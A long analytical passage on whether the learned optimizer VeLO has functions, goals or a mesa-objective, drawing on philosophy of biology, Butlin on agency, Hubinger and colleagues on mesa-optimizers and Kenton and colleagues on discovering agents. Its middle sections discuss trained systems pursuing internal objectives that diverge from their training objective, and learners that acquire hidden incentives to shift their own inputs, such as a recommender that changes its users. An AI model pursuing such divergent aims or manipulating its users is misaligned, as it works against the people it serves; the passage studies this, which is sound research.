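Millikan relies on a distinction that Elliott Sober, another philosopher of biology, drew in 1984 between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* an effect. For example, a toy might drop balls of several sizes onto a sieve that lets only the smallest through. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, there is selection of green balls, but the selection is for small size, because painting a large ball green would not get it through.

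VeLO's meta-training computed the score from the final loss of a run. Runs with a low final loss usually had good progress readings along the way, but the program ignored those readings. There was therefore selection of optimizers that produced good readings, but selection for low final losses, even though VeLO's rescaled meta-gradients did not add up to a single meta-loss. Biologists have to infer from indirect evidence which effect of a trait mattered, but for VeLO the description of the procedure is enough to establish that low final loss mattered and good readings did not.

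### Selection or design

Neander's definition does not cover VeLO, which has no genes. Millikan meant hers to apply to tools, words and customs as well as organs, but it requires copying and competition. Meta-training involves competition, because evolution strategies compare each shifted version of θ with one shifted equally in the opposite direction. Whether it involves copying is less clear, because the program discards the shifted versions and makes the next θ by adding a weighted average of many shifts to the previous one.

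Other philosophers set weaker conditions for having a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, as when a brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others. Nicholas Shea also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions. Butlin (2022) defends this view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* by pointing out that learning, like natural selection, preserves features because of their effects and can build up complex abilities over time, a description that fits meta-training well.

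VeLO is also an artifact, though, and an artifact's function may depend on what its makers intended. Shea accepts design as a further source of functions, and Capraru proposes a single analysis for functions that come from evolution and from human intention. The VeLO team combined selection with intention when it returned to an earlier version because of poor results on evaluation tasks, since it was then selecting by hand for its own purpose.

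The purpose an optimizer was selected for differs from the one its makers intended when they want more than they measure. VeLO's meta-training scored training loss, but suppose its makers ultimately wanted networks that work well on new data. In Rezk and colleagues' image-classification test, the full step prompt gave better training loss but worse performance on new data. By either standard, a good progress reading is not the final purpose, because the team supplied the readings only to help VeLO reach a low loss.

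### A function that adapts to the loss at hand

Meta-training could not have selected VeLO for lowering a loss that someone invented after it ended. Millikan's answer to this sort of problem is the *relational function*, the function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. Her example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigment in a chameleon's skin. Selection did not favor it for producing brown or green, but for producing a skin that matches whatever the chameleon is sitting on. (Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, notes that real chameleons may also change color to signal to each other.)

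If the chameleon now sits on a pattern that none of its ancestors ever encountered, the mechanism has the function of producing that pattern. Millikan calls this an *adapted function*. The patterned skin in turn has a *derived function*, which consists of whatever the mechanism was supposed to achieve by producing it, here hiding the chameleon from predators. The same steps work for VeLO:

| | Chameleon | VeLO |
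|---|---|---|
| Relational function | Match the skin to whatever is underneath | Reach a low final loss on whatever task supplies the gradients |
| What is given | A new pattern of leaves | The user's network, data and loss |
| Adapted function | Produce this pattern | Reach a low final loss on this task |
| Product | The patterned skin | Updates to this network |
| Derived function of the product | Hide the chameleon | Help bring this loss down by the last step |

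An update can therefore have the function of lowering the final loss even if it raises the loss halfway through a run or doesn't help at all.

A frozen rule can gain a function whenever someone opens a new dataset, which may seem suspicious. Garson finds it inelegant to add derived functions to a theory that should manage without them, and Capraru objects that derived functions rest on a different basis from ordinary ones. Roloff replies that derived functions add nothing to the theory, because an adapted function is the old relational function described together with the present circumstances. An adding machine likewise does its usual job when it returns a sum that no one has computed before.

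This reasoning would fail for an adding machine that looked up each answer in an enormous table. Millikan notes that no general principle would explain its correct answers, and that it would be wrong to say its function was to produce sums in general. Similarly, an optimizer that recognized each practice task and replayed a stored list of updates would have no function concerning new losses. VeLO as a whole is unlikely to work this way, since it got good results on speech recognition and other unfamiliar tasks. Its step sizes may be more like the table's stored answers, since they could depend on details of the practice runs that don't carry over to new tasks.

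### How far this reconciles the meta-loss and the inner loss

Each run affected the meta-loss, an average over many runs, only through its own final loss. Meta-training therefore favored an effect within single runs, a low loss on the present task, which we can describe without mentioning the average. That low loss contributes to a low average, as pumping blood contributes to staying alive.

Millikan says that most biological traits have a series of functions, each of which helps to bring about the next, and that no trait has a single proper function. During meta-training, VeLO's updates helped to produce a low final loss, which helped to produce a low meta-loss and then a change in θ. In use, the series ends at the final loss because no one computes a meta-loss. Peter Schwartz proposed counting only the effects that a trait still sometimes produces, and Millikan finds this restriction sensible.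 Under it, the frozen VeLO still has the function of lowering the present task's final loss, but no longer that of lowering the average final loss.

This works well for VeLO because its meta-training scored the same kind of loss that users supply. Some of the 2019 optimizers of Metz and colleagues received training gradients but were scored on validation loss. Their relational function is to reach a low validation loss on the present task, although they receive no measure of it during a run. So a relational function links the score to the present task, but not necessarily to the loss the user supplies.

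A relational function also covers only the kinds of variation that the rule learned to respond to. The rule U = α · (g + ¼w) suits input noise of strength 0.5. If every practice run had noise of that strength, the rule does not have the function of adjusting to stronger noise. Similarly, a lizard whose ancestors were always brown and lived on brown soil does not have the function of turning green on grass.

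When tasks compete, functions also become a matter of degree. In the earlier example with one learning rate for two tasks, lowering the flatter task's loss contributed very little to the choice of α. Millikan thinks that setting a minimum contribution for an effect to count as a function serves no theoretical purpose. That is reasonable in biology, but it means users can't always determine from the optimizer's history whether its function includes tasks like theirs.

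### The frog and the fly

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs live, these are mostly flies, which are food. Frogs that caught food also caught flies and small dark things, so their evolutionary history seems to fit several descriptions of what the frog's visual system is for. A theory of mental content has this *indeterminacy problem*, as *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines it, if it permits several contents where science and common sense permit only one.

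VeLO's history has the same ambiguity. In its practice runs, a low final loss largely went together with a good progress reading, and every final loss was a loss within 200,000 steps. Sober's distinction gives a reason to reject the progress reading as what VeLO was selected for, because the score did not depend on it. But the distinction doesn't rule it out completely. Frogs get food by catching small dark things, so catching them is one of the functions in the series. If VeLO reaches low final losses by keeping its loss trend falling, then keeping the trend falling is also one of its functions, though only as a means to a low final loss.

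Millikan proposes one of several ways to choose between the descriptions of the frog's visual state. She asks what had to be true for the response to that state to do its job in the usual way. The tongue fed the frog's ancestors only when it caught food, so the state means that food is present, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. VeLO's loss features helped in meta-training because they corresponded to the real training loss. By the same reasoning, a feature near 1 means that the training loss is diverging, and it misrepresents the training loss if someone computes it from validation data.

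Neander argues instead that selection can only favor a sensitivity that a system has. The frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so its visual state means that something small, dark and moving is present. On this view, VeLO's loss features would represent recent training losses. They could not represent the final loss, because it does not yet exist and so cannot cause them.

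Both replies narrow down what the loss features indicate, but neither implies that VeLO's ultimate purpose is to get a good reading from them. Even if the frog's eyes only detect small dark things, its tongue still has the function of getting food.

Some bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into oxygen that kills them. It is unclear whether the bacteria are misreading where the safe mud is or correctly detecting the local magnetic field. In reply, Fred Dretske suggested a further requirement in 1986, that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can have a state with one definite meaning. He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. VeLO cannot learn to use a new kind of reading once its weights are frozen, so under Dretske's early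 proposal its readings would have no single definite meaning.

The limit of 200,000 steps requires a different reply. Millikan discusses fruit flies that developed thicker skins over many generations in high heat. Such skins would also protect the flies from cold, so Sober describes their function as insulation rather than protection from heat. Millikan agrees, because the same principle explains both effects. She adds that astronauts on the moon use the balance organs of the inner ear for their normal function, although none of the astronauts' ancestors lived in such weak gravity.

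Applied to VeLO, this means that its function extends beyond 200,000 steps as far as the explanation of its success does. Moving against the gradient can lower a loss at step 300,000 for the same reason as at step 300. But VeLO's step sizes may depend more closely on the lengths of its practice runs, and its final loss on the materials network got worse when it was given 200,000 steps or more. We could say either that VeLO has the broad function but lacks the conditions it needs to perform it, or that its function never covered such runs. To decide, we would need to know how VeLO achieved low losses in its practice runs, and we can't tell that from the history of its scores.

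### Functions without aims

Even when a trait has a definite function, the creature may seek something else. Paul Pietroski imagined color-blind animals called kimu, in which a mutation produces a pleasant inner state in response to red. Kimu with the mutation climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. But if someone plants a red flag among the predators, these kimu will walk towards it. Pietroski used the example to criticize Millikan's theory of content, which implies that the inner state means that the area is free of predators.

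Whatever the state means, the function of climbing the hill is to avoid predators, but the animals' choices follow the color red. Similarly, an optimizer might try to keep its loss trend falling for its own sake, even though meta-training selected it for low final losses.

Many things with functions, such as the heart, have no aims. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that whole organisms carry out their adaptations without aiming at fitness. Alex Turner similarly argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not seek the reward used in training. VeLO's function may still be to reach a low final loss, but concluding that VeLO aims at one requires a further premise.

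### Butlin's conditions for a goal

Butlin tries to supply such a premise without requiring anything like human planning. He holds that a system is an agent, and has goals, if it meets two conditions:

1. It matches some of its outputs to its inputs, and it came to do so through a process that involves learning.
2. That process is sensitive to the later effects of outputs. Information about how outputs change subsequent inputs must influence it, and it must have the function of promoting a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

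AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets only the first condition. During training, the label it gave one picture had no effect on which picture came next. A system that learns to play Atari games meets both, because it can learn to make a move that earns nothing now but leads to a higher score later. Butlin counts such a system as an agent even after its makers stop training it, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

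There is a good case that VeLO meets the second condition, because each update changes the weights and therefore the next gradient, and meta-training scored complete runs. Evolution strategies don't record which update led to which later state, but Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, which doesn't represent the states that actions lead to and learns from the total reward that follows them. Evolution strategies use even less information, a single score per run, but the later effects of updates still influence that score.

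The first condition is harder to judge because it depends on whether meta-training is VeLO's own learning or the equivalent of its evolution. Butlin does not count a plant as an agent just because evolution gave it flowers that change color at the height of summer. Meta-training resembles learning because it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights in response to feedback, much as AlexNet's training did. It resembles evolution because it happens entirely between runs, and each new run starts with no memory of the last. If meta-training counts as learning, then on Butlin's account VeLO's goal is a low final loss in the present run, since this is the feedback that meta-training promoted.

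The account has odd consequences for simple rules. Either a 100-step score or a one-step score can select the update rule φ − 1.80g, depending on the practice task, but only the 100-step score is sensitive to how one update affects the next. If tuning a learning rate counts as learning at all, the account implies that a copy of the rule selected by the 100-step score has a goal, while an identical copy selected by the one-step score has none. Butlin accepts this kind of result. He denies that a system trained only to copy an agent's outputs is itself an agent, even if the two behave alike.

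We therefore can't use goals of this kind to predict how an optimizer will act in a new situation, because optimizers with identical rules act identically, whatever their goals. Butlin says his account is not meant to describe having a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed behavior from habit in animals. The account also does not establish that VeLO is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

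### An outer loop that changed what learners did

Selection can nevertheless change behavior in ways that a learner's own training signal would not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could improve their later results by changing their own future inputs. The researchers wanted the learners to ignore this opportunity and gave them training signals that covered only the present step.

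In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depended on its previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present step's reward by ½ but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −½ per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Each agent's policy was a single number that determined its probability of defecting, and its learning rule used only the present reward. Trained this way, agents almost always learned to defect.

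Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents at once. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst 20% with copies from the best 20% and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. It ranked agents only by their reward at the last step of the interval. With large populations, agents now often learned to cooperate.

A prediction test gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but reduced the error at the next one. Ordinary training left the prediction near zero, while the outer loop often pushed it above 0.5.

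The outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner learning rule, but this can't fully explain the cooperation, because agents also cooperated when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step and is therefore receiving a better reward.

Separate experiments tested the two explanations. A different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over an interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning set to consider only immediate reward, with no outer loop, still settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its estimates attributed to the present choice a reward that the previous choice had made possible.

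The Q-learning result is another case where selection and design differ. The researchers intended the agents to maximize their present reward, and by that standard cooperation is a failure. But cooperation persisted because earlier cooperation had raised later rewards, and on a historical account of function, that seems enough to make raising later rewards its function. Cooperation is still not evidence that the agent aims at those rewards. In the version with an outer loop, the policy is a single number with no inputs, so the agent can't represent its future rewards or change its choice when cooperation stops paying.

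Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This *context swapping* brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where learners chose articles for users whose interests and loyalty changed in response. The outer loop made click predictions more accurate in this simulation, but it also made users change faster. Among equally accurate learners, those trained with the outer loop changed users more only if they were right more than 60% of the time.

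For VeLO, the counterpart of cooperating is an update that accepts a higher loss now for a lower final loss. Meta-training favored such updates because it scored whole runs. However, the outer loop in these experiments copied learners in the middle of training, while each of VeLO's practice runs started from new random weights. Accepting a higher loss in one run could not improve the starting point of the next, so meta-training did not select VeLO to influence later runs.

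## What the optimizer represents and computes

Another view is that a system's target is an objective that the system contains and uses to choose what it does, rather than one inferred from outside through its selection history or behavior. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed this view for trained systems in general in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is whatever its training shaped it to achieve, from its goal, which is whatever its internal optimization aims at. A trained system always has a purpose in this sense but may have no goal.

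### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program is an optimizer because it compares plans. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and two systems can behave alike even if only one of them is an optimizer.

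Training is also an optimizer, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the *base optimizer*. It selects systems according to the *base objective*. A trained system that is itself an optimizer is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its search is the *mesa-objective*. For VeLO, the base optimizer is meta-training, and the base objective, as far as VeLO had one, is the meta-loss.

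A learned optimizer is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer. VeLO's task is to train networks, and a rule might do this well without searching. Hubinger and colleagues set learned optimizers aside because they were interested in optimization that arises inside a trained system, whatever its task. A learned optimizer could still be a mesa-optimizer if it searched internally for good updates.

Training does not determine the mesa-objective, because it selects systems by their output. If the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy π for its objective, the relationship is

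θ* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)]
π_θ = the π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The mesa-objective O_mesa affects the score only through the policy it produces, so training cannot distinguish two objectives that produce the same policy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise explains that a mesa-optimizer's objective and the training loss need to agree only on the training data.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else can turn on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can. They get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the one that maximizes light, even though someone who studied the timing could work out that the reward comes from the lamp, since it arrives ten seconds after the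 press.

### The definition applied to VeLO

To be a mesa-optimizer, VeLO would have to compare possible updates and choose between them using an objective it contains. Its design partly shows whether it does this.

At each step, VeLO makes a single pass through its networks and returns one update. Metz and colleagues give the change in a single weight as

0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · c) · ‖p‖

where c is the LSTM's step-size factor for the tensor, d is the tiny network's output for the weight, and ‖p‖ is the overall size of the weights in the tensor. (They mention a second output of the tiny network that also enters the update, but the printed formula leaves it out.)

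In this procedure, VeLO doesn't try out several updates and measure their losses. It couldn't, because it has neither the data nor the loss function. It also can't search over several steps by returning to the best weights so far, because it stores the lowest smoothed losses but not the weights that produced them.

*MesaNet* (2025) describes a network with a built-in optimization procedure. Some of its layers run the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly improving an approximate answer. In a language model with 400 million parameters, the number of repetitions needed to reduce the error to 0.001 depended on how difficult the equations were. VeLO does not run a loop like this within a step.

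However, a network can compare options without a loop. For two scores a and b,

max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0)

and some of VeLO's layers consist of units that compute max(z, 0). In principle, the LSTM could estimate how well a few step sizes would work and output the best one. The coefficients with which the LSTM combines stored sets of weights into the tiny network could play a similar role. They might reflect an estimate of how well each set would do, or they might just follow the clock and the gradients. Only a study of the trained weights could show which.

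VeLO's design also limits which objectives it could contain. Its meta-parameters cannot include a loss function that a user introduces after meta-training. They could include a way of estimating the final loss from the current readings, or an objective that refers to the user's loss without containing it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar possibility, in which a system receives information about the base objective as input and its own objective "points to" that information. In VeLO, such an objective might be "lower whatever loss these gradients come from".

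To show that VeLO uses an estimate of the final loss as an objective, researchers would have to alter that estimate inside the LSTM and check whether the updates changed as expected. For example, if they made long steps appear to lead to a higher final loss, VeLO should take shorter ones. Finding the estimate would not be enough. The LSTM's 512 units respond to the loss, the clock and the gradients, so an observer could probably predict the final loss from them to some extent even if VeLO made no such prediction.

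Meta-training may or may not have favored internal search. In a rough model by Hubinger and colleagues, training has an amount P of optimization to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different solution. Producing a system that can do an amount x of its own search on each task costs f(x), and training divides the rest among the N kinds. Each task then benefits from a total of

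(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, if P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is 1 when there are two kinds of task and 10, the most that P allows, when there are twenty. Internal search becomes more worthwhile as the tasks become more varied.

VeLO seems unlikely to run an elaborate search, though it may compare a few step sizes. Its very varied practice tasks and its memory should both favor search, but moving against the gradient works on nearly all of the tasks, so they don't need completely different solutions. The training program also computes the gradient for VeLO, and Hubinger and colleagues expect built-in optimization to reduce the benefit of learning more of it.

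### Inside smaller learned optimizers

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2021), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues examined how learned optimizers much smaller than VeLO work. Each was a recurrent network that ran separately for every weight and received only that weight's gradient. The team meta-trained optimizers on four tasks, scoring them by average training loss:

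- random linear regression problems
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function of two variables with a curved valley
- a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points
- an image classifier for handwritten digits, with 82,250 weights

On each task, the best learned optimizer had a lower average loss than Adam and two other hand-designed optimizers, for which the team had tried 2,500 combinations of settings.

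To see how an optimizer behaved at a given moment, the team held its memory fixed, fed in a range of gradients and plotted the updates. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends.

They also looked for *fixed points*, states of the memory that do not change as long as the gradient stays the same. Near a fixed point, the network behaves approximately like a set of separate linear equations of the form

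v(k+1) = β · v(k) + α · g + constant

where v(k) is the position of the memory along one direction at step k. Apart from the constant, this is the usual formula for momentum, with β as the share that carries over from one step to the next. If β = 0.9, for instance, the effect of a single gradient falls by half in about seven steps.

With these methods, Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified four main mechanisms:

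| Mechanism | How they identified it | Differences between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Moving the memory along the dominant direction near a fixed point shifted the update curve up or down | One or two directions dominated, but the digit optimizer used several |
| Gradient clipping | The update curve flattened for large gradients | Important on the Rosenbrock function, hardly used in regression |
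| Learning-rate schedule | With the gradient held at zero, the memory still drifted towards a fixed point, and the curve's steepness changed on the way | Clear only in regression and digit classification |
| Learning-rate adaptation | With the gradient held at larger values, the memory settled at other fixed points, where the curve was less steep | The digit optimizer had a line of fixed points even at zero gradient |

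These optimizers had no clock among their inputs, so the schedules came from the drift of their memory. The digit optimizer also used lower learning rates for biases (the constants added within each layer) than for other weights, and higher ones in later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that it was responding to differences in gradient size, but they describe this finding as "correlative, not causal". In the same optimizer, very large gradients produced smaller updates than moderate ones, and they do not know whether this has any benefit.

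They came closest to a complete explanation with a regression optimizer from an earlier stage of meta-training. A single equation of the form above, run on its own, reproduced the optimizer's behavior almost exactly. Its values of α and β matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. With more meta-training, the optimizer began to do better than momentum.

This optimizer is a clear case of a learned update rule without a mesa-objective, because it does not compare options and α and β are not an objective. α and β do carry information about the practice tasks, since their best values depend on how sharply the losses curve. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this, noting that training can give a system expectations about its tasks that have no direct bearing on its objective.

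The evidence on the other optimizers is weaker. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say that they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms fit together, and their plots could not reveal an internal search even if there were one. Suppose the loss has curvature h along a single weight. Subtracting u from the weight changes the loss by

−g · u + ½ · h · u²

which is lowest at u = g/h. One rule might calculate this change for a thousand values of u and choose the lowest, while another just divides g by h. Their plots would show practically the same straight line. Still, the mechanisms account for much of what these optimizers do without any reference to an objective, so there is no need to assume one.

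Metz and colleagues list this kind of reverse engineering as an open question for VeLO. They did measure its step sizes, which varied between tensors by up to six orders of magnitude, more than with any hand-designed optimizer they examined. This shows that VeLO adapts strongly to different parts of a network, but it doesn't explain how VeLO does so.

No comparable analysis of VeLO or another large learned optimizer seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (2025) still describes the internal states of learned optimizers as opaque. *GradMetaNet* (2025) reports that learned optimizers given a separate gradient for each data point can use the curvature of the loss to avoid unnecessary steps. But that result is based on the steps the optimizers took in a regression with two weights, not on an analysis of their internal computation.

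### Where the system ends

Whether VeLO contains an objective also depends on what counts as part of VeLO. The user's training program contains code for the loss function and its gradient. The update rule receives the gradient and loss values, but not the loss function.

The update rule might contain no objective, even though the rule, the loss function and the gradient computation together contain one and use it at every step. Similarly, a driver who follows directions over the phone may not know the address, but the driver and the caller together are navigating to it.

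*Narrowing the Focus* (2024) gives gradient descent with a tuned learning rate as the simplest learned optimizer. Here too, the loss is separate from the update rule, which only multiplies the gradient by the learning rate α. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible weights and improve them by some objective. Gradient descent fits this description only if the loss function counts as part of the algorithm. By that standard, a training program that uses VeLO is also an optimizer, and its objective is the inner loss.

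We learn little about VeLO from the program's objective, since the program would contain the same objective if Adam replaced VeLO. The user wrote that objective, so it is also not a mesa-objective, which would have to come from training.

Defining the learned optimizer as only what meta-training produced, which is the update rule with its meta-parameters, would exclude the loss function. But Hubinger and colleagues describe Universal Planning Networks as a learned system that performs optimization, even though people built the gradient descent into them. These networks run gradient descent internally before producing an output, while VeLO receives a gradient that other code has already computed. A programmer could move that code into VeLO's update function without changing any updates, and it would be odd if this gave VeLO an aim it had previously lacked.

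Even if we count the loss function as part of the system, we cannot infer what the combined system aims at from the loss alone. A program that uses the rule φ + αg contains the loss but raises it. In the example of noisy inputs, the user's code contains the training loss, but the penalty on large weights is in the rule α · (g + ¼w).

VeLO's apparent objective may also have two parts. The user's code supplies a training loss, but the gradient is computed the same way at every step. If VeLO favors a low loss at the announced last step over a low loss now, that preference must come from the update rule and how it uses the step prompt. The preference could be a represented goal or just a schedule of step sizes.

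The choice of boundary therefore depends on what we want to explain. We have to include the loss function to explain why the updates change when a user replaces the loss, but we have to look at the rule alone to explain what VeLO carries from one task to the next.

### Is explicit representation too strict?

One objection to the definition is that a system may not count as having an aim because it is efficient. The rule that compares a thousand updates counts as an optimizer, while the rule that calculates g/h directly does not, even though it gets at least as good an answer with less computation. Neural networks also rarely store anything in a clearly explicit form. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general, precise definition of an optimizer. They assume that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary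 or sufficient for one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, because otherwise almost anything would have an objective. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The paper calls the objective that a system's behavior appears to optimize its *behavioral objective*, which may be just as uninformative for other things that aren't optimizers.

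An internal objective should also affect how a learned optimizer behaves on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose every practice task had curvature 4, and the optimizer learned to subtract ¼ of the gradient from x. On the new loss ½ · 16 · x², starting at x = 1, the gradient is 16, so this rule moves x to −3 and the loss rises from 8 to 72. A rule with an internal objective, which compared possible updates by their effect on the loss, would behave the same way on the practice tasks but would move x straight to 0 on the new one.

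This is a good reason to care about represented objectives, but it doesn't show that a system needs one to adapt. Suppose the rule multiplies the gradient by ¼ only at its first step. After that, it estimates the curvature by dividing the last change in the gradient by the last change in the weight, and divides the gradient by that estimate. On the new loss, the gradient went from 16 to −48 while x went from 1 to −3, so the estimate is −64/−4 = 16. Dividing the gradient by 16 then takes x from −3 to exactly zero. This rule contains no objective and compares no options, yet it corrects its first step on an unfamiliar loss. So even if VeLO is not a mesa-optimizer, it could still adjust its updates in ways that a fixed multiplier would not allow.

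Such a rule may also have a different target from the one its success suggests. On the loss −½x², it starts at x = 1 and first moves downhill to 1.25. It then estimates the curvature as −1, and its next step takes x to zero, where the loss is highest. The rule reaches points where the gradient is zero, which were also the lowest points on every practice task. "Find a zero gradient" therefore describes its behavior better than "find a low loss", although the rule represents neither goal.

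## What changes the optimizer's behaviour, and which aim best explains it

Researchers can also look for an aim in a system's behaviour, whether or not the system contains an objective. In a causal approach, they change part of the system or its surroundings and check whether the behaviour adapts. In an interpretive approach, they look for the aim that best predicts the behaviour.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

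In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that customers responded differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The position's mechanism is the chance of slipping, and the choice's mechanism is the mouse's decision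 rule. If someone puts the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has many trials to learn this, its decision rule changes, so the mouse is an agent.

To identify the target, suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. But the mouse adapts to changes in how it gets the cheese even when getting the cheese affects nothing else, so getting the cheese is the target.

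For a learned optimizer, the main chain of variables is

update → weights → inner loss → score

with a side branch from the inner loss to the progress reading and from there to later updates. The mechanism of the update is the update rule with its meta-parameters θ. The mechanism of the inner loss is the loss function with its data, and the mechanism of the score is the formula for the meta-loss. Three changes to these mechanisms have different effects on a frozen rule and on a rule that goes through meta-training again:

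| Change | Frozen rule, during a run | Rule after renewed meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| Another inner loss | Receives other gradients and makes other updates | θ also changes to suit the new loss |
| Another progress reading | Can change its step sizes, as VeLO's did with the validation loss | θ changes so that the rule uses the reading only as far as this improves the score |
| Another meta-loss | No change | θ changes to suit the new score |

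The frozen rule's θ stays the same in all three cases, so Kenton and colleagues would not normally count the rule as an agent, just as they don't count a thermostat. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

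The rule and its meta-training together do adapt, and their target is the score. Meta-training would stop adapting θ to changes in the loss function if the score no longer depended on the inner loss. It would also stop adapting θ to changes in how the program computes the progress reading if that reading no longer affected later updates. By this test, neither the inner loss nor the reading is a target in its own right.

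However, the labels depend on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the diagram omits the real target, their method instead labels the variables that directly affect that target as targets. If the diagram omitted the score, the method would therefore label the final loss as VeLO's target. This makes little difference for VeLO, since each run's score is its final loss.

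One can also treat the network and VeLO as a single system, leaving out meta-training. VeLO trains the network, so if the user changes the loss function and trains again, the network ends up with different outputs. The combined system therefore adapts to the inner loss, which makes that loss its target. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in reinforcement learning, where one component chooses actions and another estimates their reward. A detailed diagram shows these as two agents with different targets, but a coarser one shows them as a single agent.

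### Does a fixed response count as adapting?

The frozen rule's response to a new gradient could count as adapting. By that standard, even gradient descent with a fixed learning rate adapts to one kind of change in the effects of its updates.

It does not respond if the change affects a different link. The counterpart of the rewired heater is a programming error that makes the program add updates to the weights instead of subtracting them. With this error, gradient descent on the loss ½x² with α = 0.1 moves x from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.21, and so on. Renewed meta-training would make α negative. VeLO would receive a rising loss reading and might shorten its steps, but it probably never learned to reverse them, because its practice runs never contained this error.

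A rule can correct the error without changing its parameters, for example by reversing the sign of its updates whenever the loss rose after the last step. After x moves to 1.1, this rule reverses the sign, and x goes to 0.99 and then 0.891. An optimizer could learn something similar if some of its practice tasks contained the error. So a rule with frozen meta-parameters can still adapt during a run, though whether it does depends on the change.

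Kenton and colleagues also set a stricter condition, that the response must disappear when the action has no further effects. Suppose the program computes the updates but never applies them. Gradient descent still returns αg at every step, and αg still changes if the user changes the loss function. The same is true of the rule that checks its sign. By this standard, a fixed response to a new gradient is not adaptation. Renewed meta-training would meet the condition, because every θ would get the same score and a new loss function would give no reason to change θ.

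The condition is fair only if the system can detect the change. A driver whose steering wheel has come loose keeps steering until the car fails to turn. VeLO receives the mean and variance of the weights, so in principle it could detect that they never change. But meta-training did not reward learning to do so, because VeLO's updates always had an effect there.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to the method in *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott co-wrote. The method needs someone to label some variables as mechanisms, but nothing defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the mouse example with or without these labels, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer a measure with degrees to a yes-or-no answer.

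### Which aim predicts the run?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance*: treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this helps to predict what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a practical strategy that requires no assumptions about the system's real nature. Applying the stance to an optimizer means comparing the run that each candidate aim predicts with the actual run.

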